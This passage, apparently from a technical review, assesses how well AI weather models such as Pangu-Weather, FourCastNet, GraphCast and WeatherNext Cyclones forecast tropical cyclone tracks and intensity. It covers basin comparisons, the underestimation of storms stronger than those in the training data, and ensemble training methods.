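| Pangu-Weather from ECMWF analysis | 50 | 87 | 136 | 188 | 299 |
| Pangu-Weather from ERA5 | 55 | 85 | 138 | 199 | 283 |

The second gives the mean absolute error in maximum wind, converted to knots.

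| Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 11.9 | 13.0 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| ECMWF's IFS | 18.5 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Pangu-Weather from GFS analysis | 27.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Pangu-Weather from ECMWF analysis | 28.0 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Pangu-Weather from ERA5 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 |

Starting Pangu-Weather from ECMWF's analysis instead of the GFS analysis reduced its track error at 96 hours by 24% but did not improve its intensity forecasts. The three versions' wind errors were within about 1 kt of one another at each of these lead times, and the version with the largest track errors had slightly smaller wind errors than the other two. All three had significantly larger wind errors than the GFS at every lead time, about twice as large or more.

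Most of the error came from underestimating the wind. Pangu-Weather's winds were on average more than 19 kt too low, when the average observed wind was 67 kt. The problem was worst in the strongest storms. For typhoons above 99 kt, Pangu-Weather's forecasts levelled off at about 58 kt, and even ERA5 levelled off at about 68 kt. A ceiling like this is harder to correct than a constant bias, because if a 100-kt typhoon and a 130-kt typhoon are both forecast at 58 kt, no adjustment based on the forecast wind alone can separate them.

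### Why a better starting state helped only the track

The large-scale circulation steers a typhoon, and the analyses differ in how well they capture it. Shi and colleagues checked the ECMWF and GFS analyses against weather-balloon measurements over mainland China and found that ECMWF's was more accurate. Pangu-Weather also forecast the large-scale winds and pressures around the typhoons better when it started from ECMWF's analysis.

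In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied 12 western Pacific storms. They searched for the small change to the starting state that would cause the largest error five days later in FuXi, a Chinese AI weather model. The search is practical with an AI model because the software used to train a network can also calculate how its output responds to each input. They found that weather systems far from the storm mattered more for these five-day forecasts than the storm's immediate surroundings. Better data on the distant environment can therefore improve the track forecast even if the starting state represents the storm itself poorly.

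However, ECMWF's analysis may suit Pangu-Weather partly because it resembles the model's training data, ERA5, which ECMWF also produces. The track table gives this some support. Switching between the two analyses changed Pangu-Weather's 96-hour error by 59 km, while the GFS and ECMWF's own model, each starting from its own analysis, differed by only 11 km, with the GFS more accurate. Pangu-Weather also had larger errors than the GFS at every lead time when both started from the GFS analysis, although unreliable downloads interrupted those Pangu-Weather runs, so the samples may not match exactly. A different network or analysis could give another result. *Tropical cyclone track and intensity predictions in the western North Pacific basin* (Yamaguchi, Ikuta and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pangu-Weather, started from the Japan Meteorological Agency's analysis, had significantly smaller track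 errors than the agency's conventional model.

Shi and colleagues offer two explanations for the intensity results. First, Pangu-Weather accepts only quarter-degree data. ECMWF's surface analysis has a grid of a tenth of a degree, and converting it to the coarser grid removes much of the storm's inner structure before the forecast begins. Second, networks trained to minimize average error tend to smooth their forecasts.

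Typhoon Mawar suggests that the coarse input is not the whole explanation. ERA5 was already on Pangu-Weather's grid, so the version that started from it lost no detail in conversion. Its storm still had a weaker ring of wind than ERA5's, and stronger winds in the eye, where the air should be nearly calm. At the 925-hPa level, less than a kilometre up, Pangu-Weather's strongest winds were roughly 10 m/s (19 kt) below ERA5's whichever analysis it started from. The storm was not short of moisture, since the flow of water vapour around it was similar in all the models. The network seems to have weakened the storm as it stepped the forecast forward, which would also erase most of the differences between the starting states.

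The test doesn't show whether a much more detailed starting state would help a model that could use it. *DaYu-TC* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It describes a regional AI model of the western North Pacific, with a grid spacing of a tenth of a degree, that takes the large-scale weather from a global AI model and forecasts the finer detail itself. On 16 storms from 2023, adding it to Pangu-Weather cut the wind error by 24%, and adding it to GraphCast cut it by 29%, without any retraining. These improvements are far larger than the one Shi and colleagues got by changing the analysis. But the regional model differs from the global ones in more than its finer grid. It was trained on ECMWF's operational analyses, with an objective that emphasises strong winds and low pressures and gives extra weight to cyclones, so the grid may account for only part of the improvement.

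### What a difference between basins means

Sahu and colleagues found that the size of the wind errors varied from basin to basin. Ten storms per basin from one year are too few to show that the models forecast storms better in some oceans than in others, and several other things could explain the differences. The models' skill may still vary by basin, because storms form and develop in different conditions in each.

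Meari's effect on the western Pacific track errors shows the problem with small samples. For intensity, suppose a model's average wind error varies from storm to storm with a standard deviation of 12 kt. The average over ten storms then has a standard error of 12/√10, or 3.8 kt, and the difference between two basins with ten storms each has a standard error of √2 × 3.8, or 5.4 kt. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 kt. More forecasts for the same ten storms would help only a little, because forecasts for one storm tend to have similar errors.

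The mix of storms matters at least as much. Since AI models underestimate strong storms the most, a basin with many intense storms will have larger errors even if the model is equally good in every basin at forecasting storms of the same strength. The ERA5 errors that Han, Yue and colleagues measured near Shanghai illustrate how error can grow with storm strength, from about 7 kt for tropical storms to 22 kt for typhoons and 63 kt for super typhoons.

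| Basin | Tropical storms | Typhoons | Super typhoons | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 15.6 kt |
| B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 28.3 kt |

The average error is nearly 13 kt larger in basin B, although the errors for each class of storm are identical. A fair comparison would first have to match storms by strength, but with ten storms per basin, each class would contain very few.

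Agencies also average wind speeds over different periods. The dataset published with the fifty-cyclone study, *Data for "Evaluating Global Machine Learning Models for Tropical Cyclone Dynamics and Thermodynamics"* (2025), takes observed winds from the official agency for each basin, so it mixes averaging periods. A storm with a one-minute wind of 100 kt has a ten-minute wind of about 89 kt. A forecast of 60 kt for that storm is 40 kt too low by the American one-minute measure and about 29 kt too low by the Japanese ten-minute measure. Unless a study converts the winds, the same forecast looks worse in the Atlantic than in the western Pacific.

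In *TCBench*, Gomez and colleagues use American estimates for every basin, which removes this difference but does not make the estimates equally reliable. They warn that storm records are poorer in the South Indian Ocean. Random errors in the best track have a modest effect on the score. Suppose a forecast has a true root mean square error of 15 kt, and treat NOAA's rough uncertainties, 7 kt for the North Atlantic and 10 kt elsewhere, as standard deviations. The measured error would be √(15² + 7²) = 16.6 kt in the North Atlantic and √(15² + 10²) = 18.0 kt elsewhere, a difference of about 1.5 kt. A consistent bias could matter much more. If analysts in one basin rated intense storms 10 kt too low, a model that forecasts storms too weak would appear up to 10 kt better there than it was.

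### One basin, several answers

Reported errors can vary greatly even within a single basin and season. Hou and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both tested Pangu-Weather on western Pacific storms from 2023. Shi and colleagues found a five-day wind error of about 34 kt. Hou and colleagues' results imply an error of about 50 kt, because their own global model's error was about 24 m/s (47 kt), some 6% below Pangu-Weather's. The same calculation gives errors of about 51 kt for FuXi, 52 kt for GraphCast and 60 kt for FengWu, another Chinese AI model.

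Pangu-Weather's error is about 50% larger in Hou and colleagues' study because the two studies differ in their methods and storms, not because the model got worse. Hou and colleagues used the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, and American one-minute winds, which are usually higher than the Chinese two-minute ones. Their set of storms was also somewhat different. At 72 hours, the gap between studies is even wider for ECMWF's physics-based model, with an error of 19 kt in one and about 37 kt in the other. Differences this large within one basin are a good reason to distrust comparisons between basins that come from separate papers.

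The choice of observations can change which model performs best. Bandai, Kosaka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI weather models' tropical cyclone intensity forecasts*, tested AI models on all 26 named North Pacific storms of 2024, using Japanese best tracks. Aurora was competitive with ECMWF's model on intensity, a better result than in the fifty-cyclone study. This may be because they used a version of Aurora with further training on ECMWF's analyses and reduced ECMWF's forecasts to a quarter-degree grid. The ranking changed when they checked the models against wind and pressure readings from two unmanned surface craft near Okinawa, which five of the storms passed. Each craft measured conditions at its own location, not the storm's peak wind, so the readings cannot replace the best track, but they show that a model can match the official record well and conditions at sea less well.

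Weng and Gori (2025), in *Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones*, used a different reference, ERA5, to evaluate storms from Pangu-Weather and Aurora in the North Atlantic and western Pacific. This comparison can show whether a network reproduces the storms in its training data, but not how closely its storms match real ones.

However, when models are compared on the same storms and observations, it is well established that this generation of AI models underestimates typhoon intensity in the western Pacific. In addition to the 2023 results, *Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM)* (2025) reports that most of the AI models tested on the 2024 typhoons, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, significantly underestimated intensity under the official Chinese scoring rules. ECMWF's model also underestimated intensity.

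Evidence from other regions is more limited. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of each storm's intensity at its first landfall. AI models mostly beat ECMWF's physics-based model on pressure in the Western Hemisphere, but were uniformly worse on wind in the Eastern Hemisphere. This may only reflect AI models' familiar tendency to forecast pressure better than wind, rather than a difference between regions.

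The North Atlantic results in *TCBench* show more directly that a result from one region may not hold in another. Gomez and colleagues trained a statistical correction for Pangu-Weather that made its intensity forecasts competitive worldwide in 2023. In the North Atlantic, the wind error of one version of the correction rose steeply with lead time, and at the longest lead times it was larger than the error from assuming that the storm's intensity would not change. At most about 2,000 forecasts from that version were scored there, compared with about 5,500 for the no-change assumption, so the storms in the sample may account for some of the difference.

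## Storms stronger than any in the training data

The AI models in these trials underestimated strong storms even though their training data contained many of them. A storm stronger than any in the data might be even harder to forecast. Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the available record. A physics-based model applies the same equations to such a storm as to any other. A neural network can forecast it only if what the network learned from weaker storms also holds for stronger ones.

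In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a network on data without strong storms, then tested it on strong storms. It failed to forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. But when they removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data, the network could still forecast strong storms there to some extent.

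### Removing the strong storms

Sun and colleagues used the original FourCastNet, which was publicly available for training and costs much less to train than Pangu-Weather or GraphCast. They trained it on global snapshots from ERA5 for 1979–2015. Because ERA5's storms are weaker than real ones, the team defined storm strength by ERA5's own central pressures. A pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and they counted a storm as Category 5 if its central pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They tested the model on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that met this Category 5 definition.

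About a quarter of the training snapshots had a pressure below 988 hPa somewhere in the tropics. One version of the network trained without any of them. A control version trained on a set of the same size and mix of seasons, but with only snapshots without strong storms removed, to test whether having less data was enough to make the network worse. Two more versions each trained without the strong storms of one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

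The researchers trained five networks on each dataset, starting from different random weights. For each storm and starting time, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states, producing 255 forecasts per dataset.

| Training data | Forecast pressure in Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All snapshots | Follows the fall fairly well, but stays somewhat too high |
| A quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same as with all snapshots |
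| No strong storms anywhere in the tropics | Barely falls below 980 hPa, and rises if the storm is already strong at the start |
| No strong storms in one basin | Falls in every storm in that basin, in many to well below 970 hPa |

Sun and colleagues report these results as forecast pressures, not average errors. But every test storm fell below 970 hPa, so the version trained without strong storms typically missed the peak intensity by about 10 hPa or more.

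In September 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 74 kt in 24 hours. When the training data included all snapshots, nearly all of the 255 forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When strong storms were left out, every forecast first weakened Lee and then strengthened it very slowly, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

The other storms followed the same pattern. In forecasts that began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day, then strengthened much more slowly near that threshold. In forecasts that began a day after, the predicted storm weakened towards the strengths in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because they had become numerically unstable.

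The version trained without strong storms did about as well as the full version on global weather, cyclone tracks and Category 1–2 storms, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem.

The network's training data still included many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but it evidently also needed examples of tropical cyclones with pressures that low. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour. Winds in mid-latitude storms also depend less closely on the central pressure.

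Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed gradient-wind balance, which holds approximately in a real cyclone above the lowest kilometre or so:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward push from the pressure pattern, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a given pressure level and r is the distance from the centre. This push balances the outward centrifugal and Coriolis effects on a circular wind V, where f is the Coriolis parameter, which depends on latitude. ERA5's storms satisfied this balance, but the forecast storms did not within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had been trained on strong storms. The full version therefore forecast Category 5 storms much better without being any more physically consistent. Forcing a network to satisfy this balance might therefore do little to improve its forecasts of storms stronger than those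 in its training data.

### What transfers between basins

The results from the single-basin versions are encouraging for basins with few intense storms on record, because a network can apply what it learned from similar storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the input data implicitly include a storm's location, so the network could have learned patterns that applied only in particular places.

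But the transfer was incomplete in the western Pacific, where the version trained without that basin's strong storms matched the full version on only 3 of the 13 test storms. Sun and colleagues suggest that it had too few intense storms left to learn from, as the western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the snapshots they removed to make the version without strong storms anywhere. The North Atlantic accounted for only about 9%, so the Atlantic test left far more strong storms in the data. The Atlantic result is also based on at most seven storms. Because both versions kept the strong southern-hemisphere storms, neither test shows whether a model could apply what it learned from northern storms to southern ones, which spin the other way.

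The failure to extrapolate is more worrying when a storm is stronger than any basin's storms in the training data, because examples from elsewhere can't help. The forecast would show something like a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming, with no sign that anything was wrong.

A storm that is unprecedented for its location does not test whether a model can extrapolate to greater intensities if equally strong storms are on record elsewhere. The Category 5 hurricanes of 2025, for example, were exceptional for the Atlantic but no stronger than earlier storms in the Pacific.

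In a similar case involving rainfall, a storm in April 2024 brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, according to ERA5, nearly twice the highest value for that area in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more, and the researchers call learning from such storms "translocation". Their evidence is indirect because they did not retrain GraphCast without those storms, but they showed that its rainfall forecast for Dubai depends partly on conditions across much of the globe.

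FuXi, however, forecast less than 33 mm for the same event, so models do not always transfer what they learn, even when suitable examples exist. GraphCast also did poorly on the heaviest rainfall events in the northern hemisphere, although they were within the range of its training data. The strongest cyclones may pose the same difficulty because the training data contain few comparable examples from any ocean.

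### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested unmodified AI models in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and operational versions of the first two against HRES, the high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model.

A value after 2017 counted as record-breaking if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Only land cells outside Antarctica were included. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one weather event could produce many of them in neighbouring cells.

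Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models underestimated both how often records occurred and how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

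The wind results are only loosely relevant to cyclones. Cyclones usually peak over the ocean, which the study excluded, and a record for one inland grid cell in one month may be a fairly modest wind. The study also measured wind at fixed points, so it counts a storm of the right strength in the wrong place as an error, while a cyclone intensity score would not. HRES is also a weak benchmark for cyclones, because ECMWF's model has shown little intensity skill in the Atlantic. The study supports the general finding that these networks underestimate unusual winds, but it can't show how large the error would be in a hurricane or how a regional hurricane model would compare.

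### How much of the cap is real?

Part of the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found would appear even in an ideal forecast of the average outcome. For example, if tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34, 36 or 38°C, the best forecast of the average is 36°C. If the record is 37°C, only 38°C would break it, and the forecast would then be 2°C too low.

The effect also grows with the size of the event. Let the outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be their correlation with the best forecast of the average. For outcomes y standard deviations above normal, the forecast is too low on average by

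(1 − ρ²)y

With a correlation of 0.9, the error is 0.57 standard deviations for an event of three standard deviations and 0.76 for one of four. The error grows linearly with the size of the event, but the forecast can still exceed past values.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes a related one. Networks trained on squared error estimate the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them, so the two are different kinds of forecast. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They also selected cases by whether the forecast exceeded the record, rather than by the outcome, and HRES still beat the operational GraphCast.

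The choice of reference data also affects the comparison. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same data. For temperature records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but larger ones against the HRES analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference at every lead time they checked. The AI models' larger errors for wind records, the part of the original result closest to cyclone intensity, therefore depend less on the reference data than the temperature result does.

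Even a forecast that is too weak may contain useful information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated all the models in the same way before comparing them. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. This suggests that statistical correction could reduce the underestimation. It would work less well for typhoons if the raw forecasts level off, as Pangu-Weather's did in the Guangdong trial.

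### Newer models

When Zhang and colleagues published their results, outside scientists pointed out that FourCastNet, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are all early, deterministic models. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the researchers suspected newer, probabilistic models would have similar trouble. In probabilistic models, some ensemble members can exceed the record even if the average does not.

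So far, the evidence on heat contradicts that suspicion. Wessel and colleagues found that in 2022, 39 to 45% of record temperatures exceeded the forecasts of every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, a global model that uses Google DeepMind's FGN method, the figure was 9 to 17%.

The results for wind are less clear. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's for 2022, using a score that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the local record, including false alarms. Three of the four beat ECMWF's ensemble on wind at every lead time from two to ten days, by 16 to 19% at two days. The fourth, a small version of DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse at two days. For winds far beyond the record at ten days, two of those three, including WeatherNext 2, scored about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble. The study covered only land and used grid cells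 1.5 degrees wide, or about 170 km near the equator, so it barely tests forecasts of a hurricane's core. For actual cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that newer ensembles placed the storms better but still tended to make their winds too weak.

These results don't refute the FourCastNet experiment, because they concern local records. A globally trained network may have learned from similar or stronger events elsewhere, so it could forecast a local record without going beyond its training data. Only Sun and colleagues made sure that the training data contained no tropical storm of comparable strength. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on a newer global forecasting model. The closest test from 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, used StormGen, a generative rainfall model.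 The researchers withheld Hurricane Harvey and other extreme cases from the training data, and StormGen still produced storms more extreme than those it was trained on. But generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than forecasting when and where one will occur, and the test concerned rain rather than wind.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies, only a handful of which dealt explicitly with record-breaking events. Those studies generally favoured physics-based models, but almost all of them tested deterministic networks. The review left out preprints, where several of the more favourable results for AI ensembles have appeared.

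### Strong storms in real training data

Operational models do train on strong storms, whereas Sun and colleagues deliberately left a wide gap between the training data (988 hPa) and the test (below 970 hPa). A real record-breaking storm might exceed its predecessors by much less. Their result is best read as a warning about the rare storm stronger than any before it, not an estimate of the usual error in a Category 5 hurricane.

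However, the training data can include a storm but understate its strength. Near Shanghai, for example, even super typhoons had no more than Category 1 winds in ERA5. The true winds of an ordinary major hurricane may therefore be outside the range that a network trained only on ERA5 learned. FourCastNet weakened storms that started out stronger than those in its reduced training data. This supports the idea that ERA5's weak storms caused part of the rapid early weakening in the 2023 trial, but blurring could have had the same effect.

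Giving intense storms more weight in training can help only if the data contain them. For storms stronger than any in the data, Sun and colleagues suggest adding artificial ones, preferably from physics-based models. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made an artificial storm another way, by slightly changing the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) in a weather model. The resulting storm followed a track like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. One use they propose for such storms is as training data. Sun and colleagues caution that it is still unclear how to insert artificial storms into realistic global weather maps without making the resulting forecasts unphysical.

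## WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on records of observed storms

The early AI weather models were trained on ERA5, in which strong storms are far too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones, a model from Google DeepMind and Google Research, is also trained on best tracks, which record each storm's wind and pressure. Alet, Andersson and colleagues describe it in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature* in August 2026. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its wind forecasts had smaller errors at almost every lead time than those of the American regional hurricane models, which are built to forecast intensity.

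NHC forecasters co-wrote the paper, as did DeMaria and Franklin from the 2023 trial. The main comparisons follow NHC's scoring rules, but they are still the developers' tests of their own model.

### Turning storm records into maps

In most respects the model works like other AI weather models. The network takes two global weather states six hours apart, on a quarter-degree grid, and predicts the next one. Repeating this 60 times gives a 15-day forecast. Unlike other models, it also produces a set of maps that describe cyclones at every step.

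A best track is a table with one row per storm every six hours, and a network that outputs maps cannot learn from it directly. Alet and colleagues therefore convert each row into maps on the same grid as the weather. One map shows whether a cyclone exists, with a value of 1 at the storm's centre that falls smoothly towards 0 around it. The other maps hold the storm's maximum wind, its central pressure, the radius at which the wind peaks, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 kt extend in each of four quadrants. These maps are blank except near a storm's centre.

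For a hurricane with winds of 140 kt, the wind map has the value 140 near the centre. This value is the intensity of the whole storm, not the average wind in one grid cell, so the map can include it even when the grid is too coarse to resolve the eyewall.

Training ignores the blank cells, so the network isn't penalised for predicting a strong wind where no storm turns up. In effect, the wind map predicts how strong a cyclone would be if it were centred in a given cell, and the existence map separately predicts whether one is there. Uncertainty about a storm's position therefore doesn't have to weaken its forecast wind, whereas a network trained on squared error blurs the storm across several cells and predicts weaker winds.

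The storm's values cover a disc with a radius of 120 km. The *Peer Review File* released by *Nature*, which contains the referees' reports and the replies to them, explains this size. The disc is large enough to contain many grid cells and small enough that two storms' discs do not overlap, since no two cyclones on record came within 240 km of each other. A referee asked for a test of other sizes, but the reply was that retraining would cost too much. The cyclone maps for existence, wind and pressure also had a high weight in training, because so few cells contain a storm.

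### The continuous ranked probability score

WeatherNext Cyclones uses a method called a functional generative network (FGN), which Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* with a version that forecast only the weather. An FGN produces different forecasts from the same starting state, and training scores them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

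CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score measures the gap between the forecast probabilities and those of a perfect forecast, which would jump from 0 to 1 at the outcome. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

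For an ensemble of N forecasts x₁ to x_N, the developers use a version called the fair CRPS, which corrects for the limited number of members:

(1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − 1/(2N(N − 1)) Σ |xₙ − xₘ|

The left sum runs over all members and the right sum over all ordered pairs. Training uses only two members at a time, the fewest for which the formula works, because this leaves computing power for more starting dates. With two members, the score simplifies to

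½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

This is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The network draws both forecasts at random from the same distribution, so it cannot do well by always placing one far below the other.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to end up at 60 or 120 kt:

| How the network draws each forecast | Expected score (kt, lower is better) |
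|---|---|
| Always 90 kt | 30 |
| 60 or 120 kt, equally likely | 15 |
| 30 or 150 kt, equally likely | 30 |

The network scores best when its forecasts vary as much as the real outcomes do. Forecasting a cautious middle value lowers its score as much as exaggerating the spread does.

### From random numbers to 1,000 forecasts

The training score is calculated separately for each variable in each grid cell, then averaged, so forecasts could score well in every cell and still not form a coherent map. For example, a separate network for each cell could get the local probabilities right but predict a gale next to calm air for no reason.

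FGN gets around this by using very little randomness. At each step of a forecast, the program draws 32 random numbers and uses them to adjust the network's internal layers in the same way everywhere on the globe, so all of the roughly 87 million output values depend on the same 32 numbers. Alet, Price and colleagues suspect that under this constraint, the easiest way for the network to forecast each place accurately is to learn how places vary together, but they haven't proved it.

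The method works well in practice. When a referee raised this concern, the developers added scores for averages and maxima over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. WeatherNext Cyclones scored better than GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble model, in at least 99% of these comparisons. The method does produce some artifacts, such as faint honeycomb patterns in the humidity fields of the weather-only version.

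The random numbers represent weather that the model can't predict. The developers train four networks from different random starting weights to represent uncertainty about the model itself. For the standard ensemble, they run each network 16 times and keep 50 of the 64 forecasts, 12 or 13 from each network. For the large ensemble, they add 240 runs per network and keep 1,000 of the resulting 1,024 forecasts. One 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and the 1,000-member ensemble takes about 20 minutes on 256 of them. All the members start from the same ECMWF analysis, so the ensemble does not directly represent errors in the starting state.

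The model first trains on weather alone, using ERA5 from 1979 to early 2018. A short second stage trains only the layers that produce the cyclone maps, and then the whole network trains on weather and storm records together. The last stage replaces ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 onwards and scores sequences of up to eight steps, or two days. Training over several steps with squared error made the storms in ECMWF's AIFS much too weak. The CRPS does not reward weakening storms in this way.

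### Reading a storm off the maps

A tracker turns the cyclone maps into an ordinary storm forecast. It starts from the storm's observed position and, at each step, searches for the nearby peak in the existence map. It drops any peak with a value below 0.3, a threshold the developers chose by judgement. It then reads the wind, pressure and other values at the storm's centre from their maps. Because the tracker interpolates between grid points, the centre doesn't have to fall on one.

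The tracker does this for each member, and the ensemble mean is the average over the members that still have a storm. There is a mean as long as at least 30% of all members still have one. This matters for weak systems. If the storm has died out in 30 of 50 members and averages 45 kt in the other 20, the ensemble mean is still 45 kt.

### Intensity results for 2023 to 2025

For each test year, the developers trained the model only on data up to the end of the previous year. They scored wind against the American best-track values and compared models on the same forecasts. All the main comparisons used early guidance, meaning forecasts from six hours earlier, shifted to match the latest observations. The developers assumed the same six-hour delay for ECMWF's ensemble, although forecasters have to wait twelve hours for it, so that comparison slightly favors ECMWF.

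The comparisons below with regional and global physics-based models cover the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2023 and 2024. The table gives the number of forecasts at each lead time.

| Models compared with WeatherNext Cyclones | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAFS (both versions), HWRF and HMON | 718 | 530 | 390 | 292 | 216 |
| ECMWF's ensemble and single forecast, and the American global ensemble | 720 | 534 | 390 | 148 | 103 |
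| GenCast | 1,157 | 915 | 714 | 548 | 407 |

WeatherNext Cyclones had the smallest wind error at almost all lead times in both comparisons with physics-based models. HMON and both versions of HAFS had similar errors. Forecasts for the same storm tend to have similar errors, so the developers tested significance by resampling whole storms rather than single forecasts.

Most of the error curves have no printed values, but Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) gives the model's three-day intensity error as about 11 kt from 2023 to 2025. Alet and colleagues also compared the model's unshifted output with that of HWRF, the older regional model. At the lead time where HWRF's error reached 15 kt, the AI model's error was 4 kt lower, and it reached 15 kt 40 hours further into the forecast. By the same measure, HWRF had gained about 31 hours between 2009–14 and 2019–24. The model is also a very large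 improvement on the four earlier AI models in the 2023 trial, whose unshifted forecasts had errors of about 40 kt from day three.

GenCast's winds are too weak for the usual reason, so the developers estimated its maximum wind from its central pressure, using a standard formula that they retuned to reduce the error. This clearly improved GenCast and made it a stronger baseline than its raw winds would have been, but WeatherNext Cyclones still did better.

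The published significance tests cover position, maximum wind and the extent of strong winds, but not central pressure, which the model also forecasts. The evidence that the model beats physics-based models on intensity is therefore limited to maximum wind.

For 2025, the developers scored forecasts only for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, because the storm records for other basins were still provisional. The 2025 evaluation includes the forecasts NHC received in real time, some of which came from an earlier version of the tracker that gave less accurate intensities.

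### Rapid intensification and rare outcomes

An ensemble gives a probability of rapid intensification rather than a yes or no. If 15 of 50 members predict it, the probability is 30%, which is enough for a warning if the forecaster's threshold is 20% but not if it is 40%. A lower threshold catches more episodes but produces more false alarms.

The developers, Alet and colleagues, scored warnings of rapid intensification in the first 24 hours of each forecast, at many thresholds, for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. They report that, at a given detection rate, the AI ensemble's warnings were often but not always more reliable than those of the leading operational models, meaning that rapid intensification followed a larger share of them. Users of an ensemble can also change the threshold to trade detections against false alarms, whereas a single run of a physics-based model gives only one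 combination of the two.

The 1,000-member ensemble helps most with unlikely but costly events. If protecting a site costs a thousandth of the damage a strike would cause, protection is worth paying for whenever the probability of damaging wind exceeds 0.1%. The smallest probability above zero is 2% with 50 members and 0.1% with 1,000, so only the larger ensemble can distinguish a 0.5% risk from no risk. At this ratio of cost to loss, the developers found that the large ensemble was more valuable seven days ahead than the small one was five days ahead.

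### Strong storms and different oceans

Like other models, WeatherNext Cyclones makes larger errors on stronger storms. The correlation between the size of its error and the storm's actual intensity was about 0.38 to 0.50, depending on lead time. The developers found no significant correlation between a storm's intensity and the difference in error between their model and HAFS. They concluded that the model's advantage over HAFS is uniform from weak depressions to major hurricanes.

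That claim is somewhat stronger than the test supports. A correlation over all storms mostly reflects the many weak and moderate ones, so it could miss a change that affects only the few strongest. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the model's lead comes only from easy cases.

The developers also mapped the difference in intensity error by storm location, averaged over all lead times. The AI model improved on ECMWF's ensemble fairly uniformly across the world's basins and was much worse only in rare cases. Results against HAFS were much more mixed, and HAFS had the smaller error in many places. Neither map showed a clear dependence on the basin or on distance from land.

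The HAFS map covers only the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, where HAFS forecasts were available. Elsewhere, the only physics-based comparison is with ECMWF's global ensemble, so these results do not show that the AI model would beat a good regional typhoon model.

### Why a coarse grid was enough

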